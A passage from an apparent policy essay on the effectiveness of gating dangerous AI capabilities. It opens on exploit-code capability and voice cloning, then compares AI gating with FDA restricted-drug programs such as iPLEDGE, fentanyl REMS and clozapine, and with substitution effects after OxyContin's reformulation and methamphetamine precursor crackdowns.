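GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that a rival does not need the filtered answers. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. That training more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests in about two months. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured the model as more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploit code. Axios reported that the model learned by practising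 cybersecurity tasks. Practice works well here because a computer can check whether an exploit succeeds, so the model can learn from its own attempts without seeing any of Fable's.

A White House memorandum in April argued that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer always true and cited GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as a counterexample.

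A filter therefore probably slows down a rival that only copies, because the rival must then build its own training tasks. For hacking, the delay seems to be a few months at most. It could be longer for biology, where no computer can check whether a modified virus would behave as predicted, so a rival without the answers would need a laboratory. The point about biology is a guess, since these measurements all concern cybersecurity and AISI cautions against applying its own to other capabilities.

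### Voice cloning

Voice-cloning tools were already publicly available when OpenAI restricted its own, Voice Engine, in March 2024. The start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning to the public for over a year. Coqui, a small company in Berlin, had published the weights of XTTS, a model that could copy a voice from a six-second clip. Coqui closed in January 2024, but people who had downloaded XTTS could keep using and sharing it.

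The election misuse OpenAI feared had also begun. In January, two months before its announcement, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

The replication lag was therefore negative, and s was low from the first day. OpenAI's restriction could still have stopped some people who would have used a famous company's product but wouldn't have looked for another, and its model's imitations may have been more convincing than the free ones. But the restriction also meant that people who had lost their voices to illness had to wait or use another tool.

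Free voice-cloning tools have since improved. In 2025 Resemble AI released Chatterbox, which copies a voice from a few seconds of audio and is free, even for businesses. A developer that withholds voice cloning now can keep its own product from being used in fraud, but this will do little to hinder fraudsters, who can use the free tools instead.

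## What restricted drug programs achieved

AI developers began verifying users for gated capabilities only in 2026, so the long-term performance of such programs is still unknown. American pharmacies have had to withhold certain dangerous drugs since 1990 unless the patient meets a safety condition, such as a recent blood test. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because these drug programs mostly protect patients, or the children they might have, from side effects. Patients usually want to avoid that harm, whereas someone who asks a model for ransomware doesn't, so harm should be easier to prevent with drugs than with AI.

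A restricted drug program may enforce its condition without reducing harm, or reduce harm while keeping the drug from patients who need it.

### How a restrictive program works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a manufacturer to set up a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* defines as a program that goes beyond the drug's label to manage a serious risk. Congress created this power in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was associated with many fatal heart attacks and strokes, according to *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. FDA specifies the requirements. The manufacturer designs and runs the program, and regularly sends FDA assessments of how well it is working.

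Some REMS only require training or a leaflet. The strictest ones generally have four parts:

- Doctors and pharmacies must obtain a certificate before they can prescribe or dispense the drug.
- Patients must enrol and confirm that they understand the risk.
- Someone must document a safe condition, such as a negative pregnancy test, before the pharmacy hands over each supply.
- A registry collects reports of the harm that the program is meant to prevent.

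Wholesalers ship the drug only to certified pharmacies, so a doctor who ignores the rules should be unable to get a prescription filled. As with a hosted AI model, control depends on the supplier.

### iPLEDGE, month by month

Isotretinoin, once sold as Accutane, can cure severe acne that other drugs don't help. It can also cause life-threatening birth defects, even if a pregnant woman takes it only briefly. iPLEDGE, the program that restricts its use, is the largest REMS. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) reports more than 20,000 prescribers, more than 50,000 pharmacies and over 300,000 new patients a year.

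Until FDA began relaxing the rules, a patient who could become pregnant had to go through these steps:

1. The doctor did a first pregnancy test, explained the risks and enrolled the patient.
2. The patient used two forms of contraception, or abstained from sex, for at least 30 days.
3. A certified laboratory did a second test, normally in the first five days of the patient's menstrual cycle.
4. The doctor entered the result in a central computer system, confirmed that counselling had taken place and recorded the two forms of contraception.
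5. The patient logged in separately, answered questions about the risks and named the same two forms. If the main one didn't match the doctor's entry, the process stopped until they corrected it.
6. The pharmacist asked the system for an authorisation number, which it issued only if every entry was complete.
7. The patient collected up to 30 days' supply within seven days of giving the sample for the pregnancy test.

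The patient then had a new test every month and repeated the last four steps, usually for 15 to 20 weeks. The patient had two more tests after the last dose. A patient who missed the first seven-day window had to wait at least 19 days after the previous test to take another.

Men, and women who couldn't become pregnant, also had to enrol. FDA's reviewers defended this by saying that a pharmacist can't tell from a name who might become pregnant. They also wanted to limit everyone to a 30-day supply, because patients share leftover pills.

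### From a warning to a locked door

Isotretinoin went on sale in 1982 with little more than a warning. The manufacturer tried two weaker programs before iPLEDGE, and FDA describes what its advisers learned about each:

| Program | What the pharmacist needed | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy Prevention Program (1988) | An ordinary prescription | 36% of women of childbearing age had no pregnancy test before treatment |
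| SMART (2001) | A yellow sticker from the doctor, signifying that counselling and testing had taken place | Well over 90% of prescriptions had a sticker, but about 9% of women whose prescriptions had one reported no test |
| iPLEDGE (2006) | An authorisation number from the central system | Pharmacies dispensed 0.6 to 2 of every 10,000 prescriptions without one (2017–2021) |

Most doctors used the stickers, but some applied them without doing the test. iPLEDGE closed that gap by requiring pharmacists to check a system that holds the test result. Pharmacists enforce the test requirement about as well as any rule that depends on tens of thousands of people can be enforced.

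The authorisation is still only as reliable as the data entered. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016), a review of patients' charts, found a large percentage of discordant data and questioned whether the system was effective. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA let patients take pregnancy tests at home and report the results to their doctors. At one large institution, 15.7% of 89 patients who tested at home falsified a result. Published cases describe patients who sent stock photographs from the internet, reused a picture of an old test or edited a picture. These patients had strong reason to avoid taking the drug while pregnant. They presumably cheated because the test was a nuisance and they felt sure of the result. Well-meaning users of an AI model could have the same motive.

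Contraceptive use is harder to check than a test result, so the system has to rely on what patients report. The reasons doctors gave most often for a pregnancy were that the patient hadn't used two forms of contraception or that contraception had failed. Abstinence was the most common choice among patients who could become pregnant, but some who chose it didn't keep to it.

Because of this, a program can enforce its rule almost perfectly and still fail to prevent much of the harm. Between 62% and 72% of the patients who became pregnant conceived while taking the drug, so a genuine negative test at the start of the month couldn't have prevented those pregnancies. In the nine months to December 2021, 33 patients had a positive test just before they would have started treatment, and 177 pregnancies involved exposure to the drug. The check before treatment therefore caught about one in six of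 the pregnancies in these two groups. That may be an underestimate, since doctors didn't have to report the pregnancies they caught. It also leaves out pregnancies the program prevented by persuading patients to use contraception.

The equivalent mistake for an AI gate would be to measure leakage by counting only the unverified users who got through. That count would miss verified users who misuse the model.

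### Did fewer women become pregnant?

A 2019 study in JAMA Dermatology by John Barbieri, Arash Mostaghimi and colleagues counted 6,740 pregnancies among women on isotretinoin reported to FDA's public database of drug side effects from 1997 to 2017. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening* reported that the yearly number peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE took full effect, and settled at 218 to 310 after 2011.

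Reported pregnancies fell by more than half, but the database doesn't record how many women were taking the drug. Prescriptions declined after iPLEDGE began, according to *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*, so some of the fall may reflect fewer patients. iPLEDGE also created a central registry of pregnancies, and better reporting in its first year could have raised the peak count even if the true number hadn't changed.

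The researchers could calculate rates for only four years, using patient numbers that had come out at a public meeting in 2011. FDA otherwise kept the registry data confidential, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tough restrictions have not stopped Accutane pregnancies*. The table puts two of those years beside the later figures that FDA released in 2023:

| Period | Pregnancies | Women treated | Pregnancies per 1,000 women |
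|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 768 | 117,784 | 6.5 |
| 2009 | 388 | 115,925 | 3.3 |
| 2017–2021, per reporting period | 182–189 | Not given | 0.6–0.9 |

An earlier study put the pregnancy rate under SMART, the sticker program that preceded iPLEDGE, at 2.9 per 1,000. On these figures, iPLEDGE was doing no better after three years, though the two studies may have counted pregnancies differently.

The rate then fell a long way. The last row uses iPLEDGE's own registry, which records fewer pregnancies than the public database. But even the database's highest yearly count after 2011, 310 pregnancies, would give a rate of only about 1.5 per 1,000 for the number of patients implied by the last row. The monthly rules had stayed much the same since 2007, so they are unlikely to explain a fall that continued for another decade. The JAMA Dermatology researchers suggested other causes, including a national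 decline in teenage pregnancy and wider use of long-acting and emergency contraception.

### The Kaiser comparison

A better way to judge iPLEDGE is to follow a known group of patients from before it began to after. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) did this in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, using 8,344 women who filled isotretinoin prescriptions at Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, between March 2004 and February 2008. They confirmed each pregnancy from medical charts rather than relying on voluntary reports.

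The women had 9,912 courses of treatment and 29 pregnancies exposed to the drug. The rate of exposed pregnancies was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under SMART and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference chance could easily produce (P = 0.69). Adjusted for the timing of each course, the estimated risk under iPLEDGE was 0.76 times the risk under SMART (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.61). The result is compatible with anything from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase.

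Shin and colleagues found no evidence of a significant decrease, but a study with 29 pregnancies could easily miss a useful improvement. Kaiser's patients may also have had less to gain. The health system had its own program that documented a pregnancy test each time a pharmacy dispensed the drug, according to *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2011). If that program was running before 2006, Kaiser already had the most important part of iPLEDGE.

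### The manufacturers' case

The companies that sell isotretinoin argue that iPLEDGE works. Their joint group, IPMG, reports in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) that the program detected at least 516 pregnancies before treatment in its first 16 years. This is the most direct evidence in its favour, since each of those women had tested negative once and would probably have started the drug without a second test. But the earlier programs also recommended two tests, so iPLEDGE made a difference only for the women who would otherwise have skipped one.

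IPMG also compares iPLEDGE's rate, below 1 pregnancy per 1,000 patients, with 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 American women. The second figure is annual and would come to about 17 over a 20-week course, still far above iPLEDGE's rate. However, many isotretinoin patients are teenagers or have chosen abstinence, and the registry misses unreported pregnancies. IPMG accepts that a direct comparison isn't possible.

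Canada offers a closer comparison because its program calls for consent, two pregnancy tests and two forms of contraception but doesn't monitor compliance. IPMG puts the Canadian rate during treatment at 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 patients, citing a 2016 study by Henry and colleagues. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* reports lower figures from the same study: 186 to 367 pregnancies during treatment among 59,271 women, or 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000. The higher figures are probably yearly rates, which would be misleading to compare with a per-patient rate because treatment lasts a few months.

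Canada's voluntary program did about as well from 1996 to 2011 as iPLEDGE did in 2009, based on the lower figures. iPLEDGE's rate after 2017 is much lower than Canada's, but by then pregnancy rates had changed for other reasons. The Canadian researchers also searched health records, which should include pregnancies that an American patient might never report. iPLEDGE has clearly prevented some exposures, but there is only weak evidence that its strictest rules prevented many more than a simpler program would have.

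The number of affected children is smaller than the number of pregnancies. Of 2,720 outcomes recorded since iPLEDGE began, 124 were live births, and abortion was the most common outcome in recent years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that research found deformities in about a quarter of babies born after exposure, which would mean roughly 30 children. The number could be higher, since the registry lacks outcomes for at least a third of pregnancies.

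### What patients lost

The Philadelphia Inquirer also described a study of 418 patients in which difficulties with iPLEDGE caused 44% of the non-white patients and 30% of the white patients to start treatment late, interrupt it or end it early. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* notes that prompt treatment can bring lifelong benefits to people with scarring acne. The gap may exist because monthly appointments and strict deadlines are hardest for people who can't easily leave work or travel to a clinic.

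In each reporting period from 2017 to 2021, the system refused between 970,000 and 2.3 million authorisation attempts for women who could become pregnant, and between 330,000 and 910,000 for men. A single prescription can account for several refusals. The most common reason was that the patient hadn't yet answered the monthly questions, and many patients solved the problem quickly. Nearly all the people the system stopped posed no danger at that moment, much as with an AI safety classifier.

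About half of the 4.2 million patients who had enrolled by December 2021 couldn't become pregnant. When the system refused these patients' prescriptions, 72% to 78% of the time it was because a doctor hadn't recorded that month's counselling. The counselling was about a risk that these patients could create only by giving their pills to someone else.

The 19-day wait is the clearest case of a rule that delayed many patients for little benefit. Between 15% and 20% of women missed their first seven-day window and had to wait. Over five reporting periods, the wait found 12 pregnancies. If about 150,000 women who could become pregnant joined each year, in line with recent enrolment, the program delayed roughly 10,000 women for every pregnancy it found. An immediate second test would have found some of those pregnancies anyway. IPMG still called the wait essential, on the grounds that it keeps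 a patient from starting the drug when she is most fertile.

### When the system itself failed

On 13 December 2021, iPLEDGE moved to a new computer system because the previous contractor had decided to stop supporting the program. The new operator couldn't transfer encrypted passwords and had trouble merging the old records. Doctors, pharmacists and patients were locked out, and the call centre couldn't cope. Pharmacists needed an authorisation number for every supply, so many patients who had followed all the rules had their treatment disrupted.

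FDA suggested two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers said they couldn't put either in place quickly, according to FDA's update page, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. A month after the launch, the manufacturers reported that most users could access their accounts, though much work remained. Even a well-designed gate needs a tested way to keep supplying existing users when the checking system fails. A hospital that relies on a gated AI model to investigate an attack would have the same problem if the developer's identity service went offline.

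The failure led FDA to examine the whole program for unnecessary burdens. In March 2023 its outside advisers voted to change the 19-day wait and the monthly counselling records, but couldn't agree on replacements. MDedge's *Frustration over iPLEDGE evident at FDA meeting* reported that the advisers repeatedly complained of a lack of data, although the program had started collecting data 17 years earlier.

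That November, FDA told the manufacturers to end the wait and to require a counselling record only at enrolment for patients who can't become pregnant. It also let doctors accept home tests during and after treatment, although its reviewers had advised against this because of the faked results. Tests before treatment still have to take place in a medical setting. This is a reasonable compromise, because a faked first test could lead to a pregnant woman taking the drug. FDA approved the formal changes in February 2026, and they were due to take effect that August.

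### Thalidomide and clozapine

Isotretinoin is unusually difficult to control because so many healthy young people take it. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* notes that similarly strict earlier programs, such as those for thalidomide and clozapine, covered drugs that doctors prescribed much less often.

Around 1960, thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of children after doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women as a sedative and for morning sickness. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, on condition that the manufacturer run a restrictive program called STEPS. The program registered patients, doctors and pharmacies and required contraception and regular pregnancy tests. Very few pregnancies exposed to the drug were reported under the program.

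Thalidomide was easier to control than isotretinoin for several reasons. One company sold it and imposed the rules from the first day, so doctors never got used to prescribing it freely. It was also notorious for causing birth defects. Most important, it soon became mainly a treatment for multiple myeloma, a cancer that usually affects people too old to become pregnant. The small number of fetal exposures is therefore only partly a result of the program. A gate may look more effective than it is when few applicants could cause the harm.

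Clozapine shows the harm a gate can do when the restricted product saves lives. It is often the only drug that helps people with schizophrenia who haven't responded to other treatments, and it lowers their risk of suicide. In a small share of patients, it also destroys so many white blood cells that an ordinary infection can be fatal. From its US launch in 1990 until FDA dropped the requirement in 2025, pharmacists needed a recent blood count before they could dispense it. At first, patients had to be tested every week for as long as they took the drug. FDA later allowed testing every two weeks after six months of treatment and monthly after a year.

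This requirement suited the danger much better than a pregnancy test suits isotretinoin. A falling blood count is the first stage of the harm, so a doctor who sees it can stop the drug before an infection develops. Deaths from the blood disorder became rare under monitoring, very probably in large part because of the tests, although doctors also became better at treating the disorder.

But many psychiatrists think clozapine has been badly underused, and they often name the blood tests as one reason. Some patients refuse frequent needles or can't get to a laboratory, and some doctors avoid the paperwork. The drug's other side effects also put people off, so the tests can't explain all of the underuse. Registries record the patients who die of a blood disorder, but nobody counts those who die by suicide because they never received the drug. The loss to legitimate users, c in the earlier formula,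 can include deaths, which are much harder to see than the deaths a gate prevents.

### Fentanyl and the missing check

Fast-acting fentanyl comes as lozenges, tablets and sprays that the body absorbs through the mouth or nose. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved these products for sudden cancer pain in patients who are opioid-tolerant, meaning they have taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer. A dose can stop the breathing of anyone else.

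The FDA approved a REMS for these products in December 2011, and it began in March 2012. Doctors and pharmacists had to take training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement, and only certified pharmacies could dispense the drug. These requirements resembled iPLEDGE's, but the program had no equivalent of iPLEDGE's monthly test result. A doctor signed a form when a patient enrolled, but no one had to document the patient's tolerance with each prescription.

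Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), used a freedom of information request to obtain 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the program. They could follow what the manufacturers told the agency each year and what it did in reply:

| Manufacturers' report | What it contained | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.6% of surveyed doctors wrongly thought that patients without tolerance could have the drug | Loosened the wording of the doctor's declaration |
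| 24 months (December 2013) | 39.4% of surveyed doctors prescribed it for chronic pain not caused by cancer | Asked the manufacturers to track prescriptions to patients without tolerance (August 2014) |
| 36 months (December 2014) | No cases of improper prescribing detected | Asked for an analysis of insurance claims (August 2015) |
| 48 months (December 2015) | 51% of patients (12,916 of 25,322) were not opioid-tolerant | Asked for a more detailed analysis (November 2016) |
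| 60 months (December 2016) | 34.6% to 55.4% were not tolerant, depending on the product | Concluded that the program was not meeting its overall goal, and asked for more analysis (December 2017) |

FDA's first response weakened the rule. Doctors originally had to declare, "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this restricted clinical judgement, FDA changed the declaration to say that the doctor understood what tolerance meant. A doctor could then sign it truthfully while prescribing to a patient who was not opioid tolerant.

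The surveys made the program look better than it was. At 12 months, about 87% of the doctors who responded knew that the drug was unsafe for patients without tolerance. But only about 6% of the doctors whom the manufacturers contacted over the five years completed a survey before it closed. Doctors who know the rule may also still break it, and the insurance claims recorded what they had actually prescribed.

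The estimates from insurance claims could be too high, because a patient who paid cash for other opioids or received them in hospital might wrongly appear not to be opioid-tolerant. FDA therefore had reason to ask the manufacturers to validate their method. The HHS Office of Inspector General cites another figure from the 48-month data, that 42% of patients were not opioid-tolerant at their first prescription. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for any of these rates to be acceptable.

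The program's written procedure for punishing doctors listed prescribing to a patient without tolerance as a violation. The manufacturers looked for violations mainly through call-centre reports, outreach and the program's database. They reported none, although their own claims analysis had found 12,916 such patients. Rollman and colleagues found no report that the manufacturers had removed any doctor for inappropriate prescribing. The manufacturers profited from these prescriptions, so they had little reason to look harder. An AI developer that relies on complaints to find misuse by its verified customers could make the same mistake, especially if those customers pay well.

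Prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl dropped in the program's first year and then rose almost to their earlier level, according to Psychiatric News' *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (2019). FDA's analysis found that rates of abuse, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, increased after the program began. Of 291 deaths associated with the drugs, as many as 57% may have involved uses that FDA hadn't approved. These figures give no sign that the program helped, though they don't show that it made things worse, because opioid abuse was rising across the country.

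The documents didn't measure the program's burden on cancer patients, so it is unknown whether any went without pain relief. In March 2019, seven years after the fentanyl program started, FDA announced that doctors would have to document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription and that all outpatients would join a registry. This added the check that iPLEDGE had from the beginning.

### Programs without a baseline

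In a 2013 report on REMS in general, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that half of the manufacturers' assessments it reviewed were incomplete and that fewer than 15% of the programs had met their goals. FDA had no reliable method for judging whether a program worked, and its reviewers missed their 60-day deadline for almost every assessment.

The 2020 report examined two opioid programs in detail and found much the same problems. FDA needed records of what doctors did, but the fentanyl manufacturers sent surveys about what doctors knew. FDA kept asking for better data, and each request took much of another year. The inspector general attributed this to the agency's careful, evidence-based approach to decisions. That caution makes sense when FDA is deciding whether a new drug works, but it is much less suitable when half the patients in a safety program may be getting a drug that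 could kill them.

The second program covered long-acting opioids, such as some forms of oxycodone, and relied mainly on voluntary training for doctors. It aimed to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths. FDA had earlier figures for these outcomes but couldn't separate the program's effect from those of other federal and state efforts. The manufacturers also repeatedly missed their targets for the number of doctors trained. In 2018, FDA changed the goal to educating prescribers, which is easier to count but provides little evidence of whether anyone is safer.

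Other weaknesses came from how FDA set up the programs. Manufacturers of similar drugs submitted combined data, which could hide a problem with one product. Some opioid companies used deceptive marketing that contradicted the safety training they were funding. FDA also had limited power to punish a manufacturer whose program fell short.

Most of these gaps are impossible to fill afterwards. Measuring what a restriction achieves requires recording the harm before the restriction starts, and either finding a comparable group it doesn't cover or introducing it in some places before others. FDA launched iPLEDGE nationwide all at once, which ruled out such a comparison. AI developers could still avoid this problem by recording how often people attempt and complete harmful tasks before changing a gate, and by widening access in stages so they can compare people who have access with those who don't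 yet.

The inspector general made seven recommendations in 2013. By September 2020, FDA still hadn't carried out three of them, including the one to identify failing programs and act to protect the public.

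## What happened when restricted drugs had substitutes

A safety program's records leave out anyone who gets the drug, or something like it, elsewhere. Switching to another source or product is called substitution, and it's hard to measure because few people report it. Economists therefore look for a sudden restriction and compare the places it affected most with those it affected least, or the months before it with the months after. OxyContin and methamphetamine both offer natural experiments of this kind. The evidence on sodium oxybate and isotretinoin is thinner.

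### The pill that became hard to crush

OxyContin's reformulation is the closest match to gating one capability. Purdue Pharma launched the drug in 1996 as a painkiller that released oxycodone, an opioid, over 12 hours. Each pill held a large dose, and people who crushed it could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. The new version cost the same and relieved pain in the same way, so patients who swallowed it whole lost little or nothing (c was close to zero in the formula given earlier). However, people could still swallow too many pills, and some found ways to defeat the coating.

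The change worked if judged by OxyContin misuse alone. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) finds that self-reported misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

They then looked at deaths. Every state got the new pill at the same time, so they compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. If the reformulation led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest. Before 2010, a state's heroin death rate was almost unrelated to its OxyContin misuse. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the high-misuse states. One standard deviation more misuse (a typical difference between states) was associated with about 0.5 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, compared with an average of about 1 before the change. Extended to the whole country, the estimate implies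 that the reformulation caused as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

The main doubt about this result is that other policies changed around the same time. Florida, for example, was closing clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone. But the pattern remained when Alpert and colleagues left Florida out, and misuse of painkillers in general didn't predict the rise in heroin deaths.

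In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) searched for the month in which each national trend was most likely to have changed. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. None of the seven other opioids that the US government tracks showed a significant downturn at that point, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely explanation.

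### The net effect on deaths

Neither study found that the reformulation reduced overdose deaths nationally. Alpert and colleagues found no detectable change in the total, but their estimates were too noisy to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Evans and colleagues write that each prevented opioid death "was replaced with a heroin death", but their test only failed to reject one-for-one replacement, which doesn't show that it happened.

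Their comparison between groups of states is more informative. They sorted states by how much oxycodone pharmacies had received and by heroin deaths, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. In states with a lot of oxycodone and little heroin, combined deaths from opioids and heroin grew more slowly after the reformulation. In states with a lot of both, the growth didn't slow. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.014). The restriction began in the same month in both groups, but it seems to have helped only where heroin was scarce.

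The longer-term results look worse. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states to 2017. By then, each additional standard deviation of initial misuse was associated with 4.7 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people. They argue that the reformulation sent new customers to illegal dealers, whose market grew and then changed as suppliers mixed in fentanyl. Cocaine deaths also rose more in states with more initial misuse, mainly deaths that also involved fentanyl or another synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula found no relative fall in first-time admissions for opioid treatment, although one hope for the new pill had been that fewer people would become dependent.

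The finding for the first three years is more secure than the one for 2017, because over seven years the states could have diverged for reasons unrelated to Purdue. Fentanyl spread first in the east, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder that mixes easily with fentanyl, and that could have happened whatever Purdue did.

### Which substitute did people choose?

Several researchers dispute how much of the rise in heroin deaths the reformulation explains. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used newly public sales records that separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20% by strength. The generic pills stayed easy to crush. In metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse, extra sales of generic oxycodone offset 68% of the extra fall in OxyContin sales.

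When Zhang and Guth included both OxyContin and the generic in their analysis, the link between OxyContin and heroin deaths disappeared. When they left out the generic, they got the same result as the earlier studies. They conclude that the reformulation had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths.

Zhang and Guth have good evidence that users switched to generic pills, but their evidence on heroin is weaker. Areas that used a lot of OxyContin also tended to use a lot of generic oxycodone, so the two products' effects are hard to separate. In the main year-by-year test, generic oxycodone had no statistically significant link with heroin deaths either, although a simpler before-and-after comparison did find a link. The OxyContin effect also reappeared at state level when they used a different measure of misuse. Zhang and Guth accept that some users may have moved to heroin, and say they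 have refuted only the idea that the reformulation was the sole cause of the epidemic, which Alpert and colleagues had never claimed.

Another legal substitute was Opana ER, a similar slow-release pill made by Endo. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that Opana ER use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin changed, enough to offset about 41% of OxyContin's national decline. Endo then made its own pill hard to crush in February 2012, and there was a further shift to heroin in states that had used a lot of Opana ER. Graham and colleagues estimate that without Opana ER as an intermediate step, the growth in heroin deaths from 2009 to 2016 might have been up to a third smaller. This assumes that people who couldn't get Opana ER wouldn't have gone straight to heroin.

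The 68% and 41% figures cover different places, but they add up to more than the whole decline, even before counting anyone who chose heroin. Some of the extra pills must have gone to other people, so sales alone can't show how many individuals switched.

*Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that, when shipments are counted in tablets, West Virginia's move to illegal opioids fits the peak in prescription shipments in the third quarter of 2011 better than it fits the reformulation a year earlier. When shipments are measured by strength, the peak comes later and the reformulation fits better. The study covers one state and has no comparison group, so it is a reason for caution about the 80% figure but does not refute it.

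Pain News Network's *Did OxyContin's Reformulation Really Lead to More Heroin Use?* describes a survey study in which the odds of starting heroin fell after the reformulation among people who had misused OxyContin. But household surveys miss many of the heaviest users and everyone who has died, and people tend not to admit to using heroin.

These disputes are mostly about which drugs people switched to, and much less about whether the new pill reduced deaths overall. In September 2020, the FDA's outside advisers reviewed Purdue's studies and other published data. Most concluded that the reformulation had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin but not overall opioid abuse or overdose, according to The Hospitalist (2020).

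### When the substitute does more harm

In the earlier formula, s can fall to zero but no further, so the worst a gate can do is prevent nothing and burden legitimate users. OxyContin shows that a restriction can also add harm. Suppose that a share q of the people it stops move to a substitute that is k times as harmful, and that the rest give up. Then

change in harm = q × k − 1

as a share of the harm they did before. The restriction backfires if q × k is more than 1.

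Rough figures for OxyContin come close to that point. In a survey of OxyContin users in treatment, which Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those chose heroin. That makes q about 0.23. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15% of people who take painkillers recreationally die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin, so k is about 3.3. The product is 0.77, so deaths would fall by only 23% even if everyone who didn't choose heroin had stopped taking opioids, but only 3% of those surveyed said they had stopped using drugs. If fentanyl made heroin twice as deadly, the product would be 1.54 and deaths would rise by more than half.

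### Cutting off methamphetamine's ingredients

With OxyContin, the users found a substitute. With methamphetamine, the producers did. Makers of the drug need particular chemicals, known as precursors, some of which companies also use in ordinary medicines. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors going into the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed:

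| Measure | Change after the crackdown | Time to return to about the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | 18 months |

Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime. They mainly compared the months before and after, so something else could have contributed, but it is hard to think of another reason for purity to collapse so suddenly.

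If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the crackdown prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. That is a real benefit from closing two businesses, but it was temporary because producers found other suppliers and ingredients.

From the mid-2000s, US pharmacies had to keep cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor, behind the counter and limit how much each customer could buy. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that introduced such rules at different times. The number of small home laboratories fell by about a third, but there was little evidence that people used less methamphetamine. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, didn't depend on American pharmacies. The rules probably still prevented some fires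 and poisonings in home laboratories, but they also meant that people with colds had to ask a pharmacist for these medicines.

### A program with almost no diversion

Sodium oxybate, sold as Xyrem, treats narcolepsy. It is a form of GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties and that criminals have used to drug victims. When Xyrem went on sale in the United States in 2002, a single central pharmacy handled every prescription and shipped the drug directly to registered patients. Such a pharmacy can easily spot a patient who gets prescriptions from two doctors or keeps reporting lost bottles.

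Very little of the drug seems to be diverted. Wang, Swick and colleagues (2009), in *Safety Overview of Postmarketing and Clinical Experience of Sodium Oxybate*, counted five reported cases among about 600,000 bottles, or one in 120,000. The manufacturer funded the work, and a patient who gives some to a friend is unlikely to report it. But even if the true number were a hundred times higher, fewer than one bottle in a thousand would have been diverted.

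The program can prevent nearly all diversion of Xyrem and still have little effect on GHB abuse, because people can get GHB from illegal producers, who make it from an industrial solvent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of abused GHB would come from pharmacies without the program, and that the program stops 99% of that. Abuse would still fall by less than 2%. Tightening the program further could reduce abuse by almost nothing, but controls on the solvent might reduce it more.

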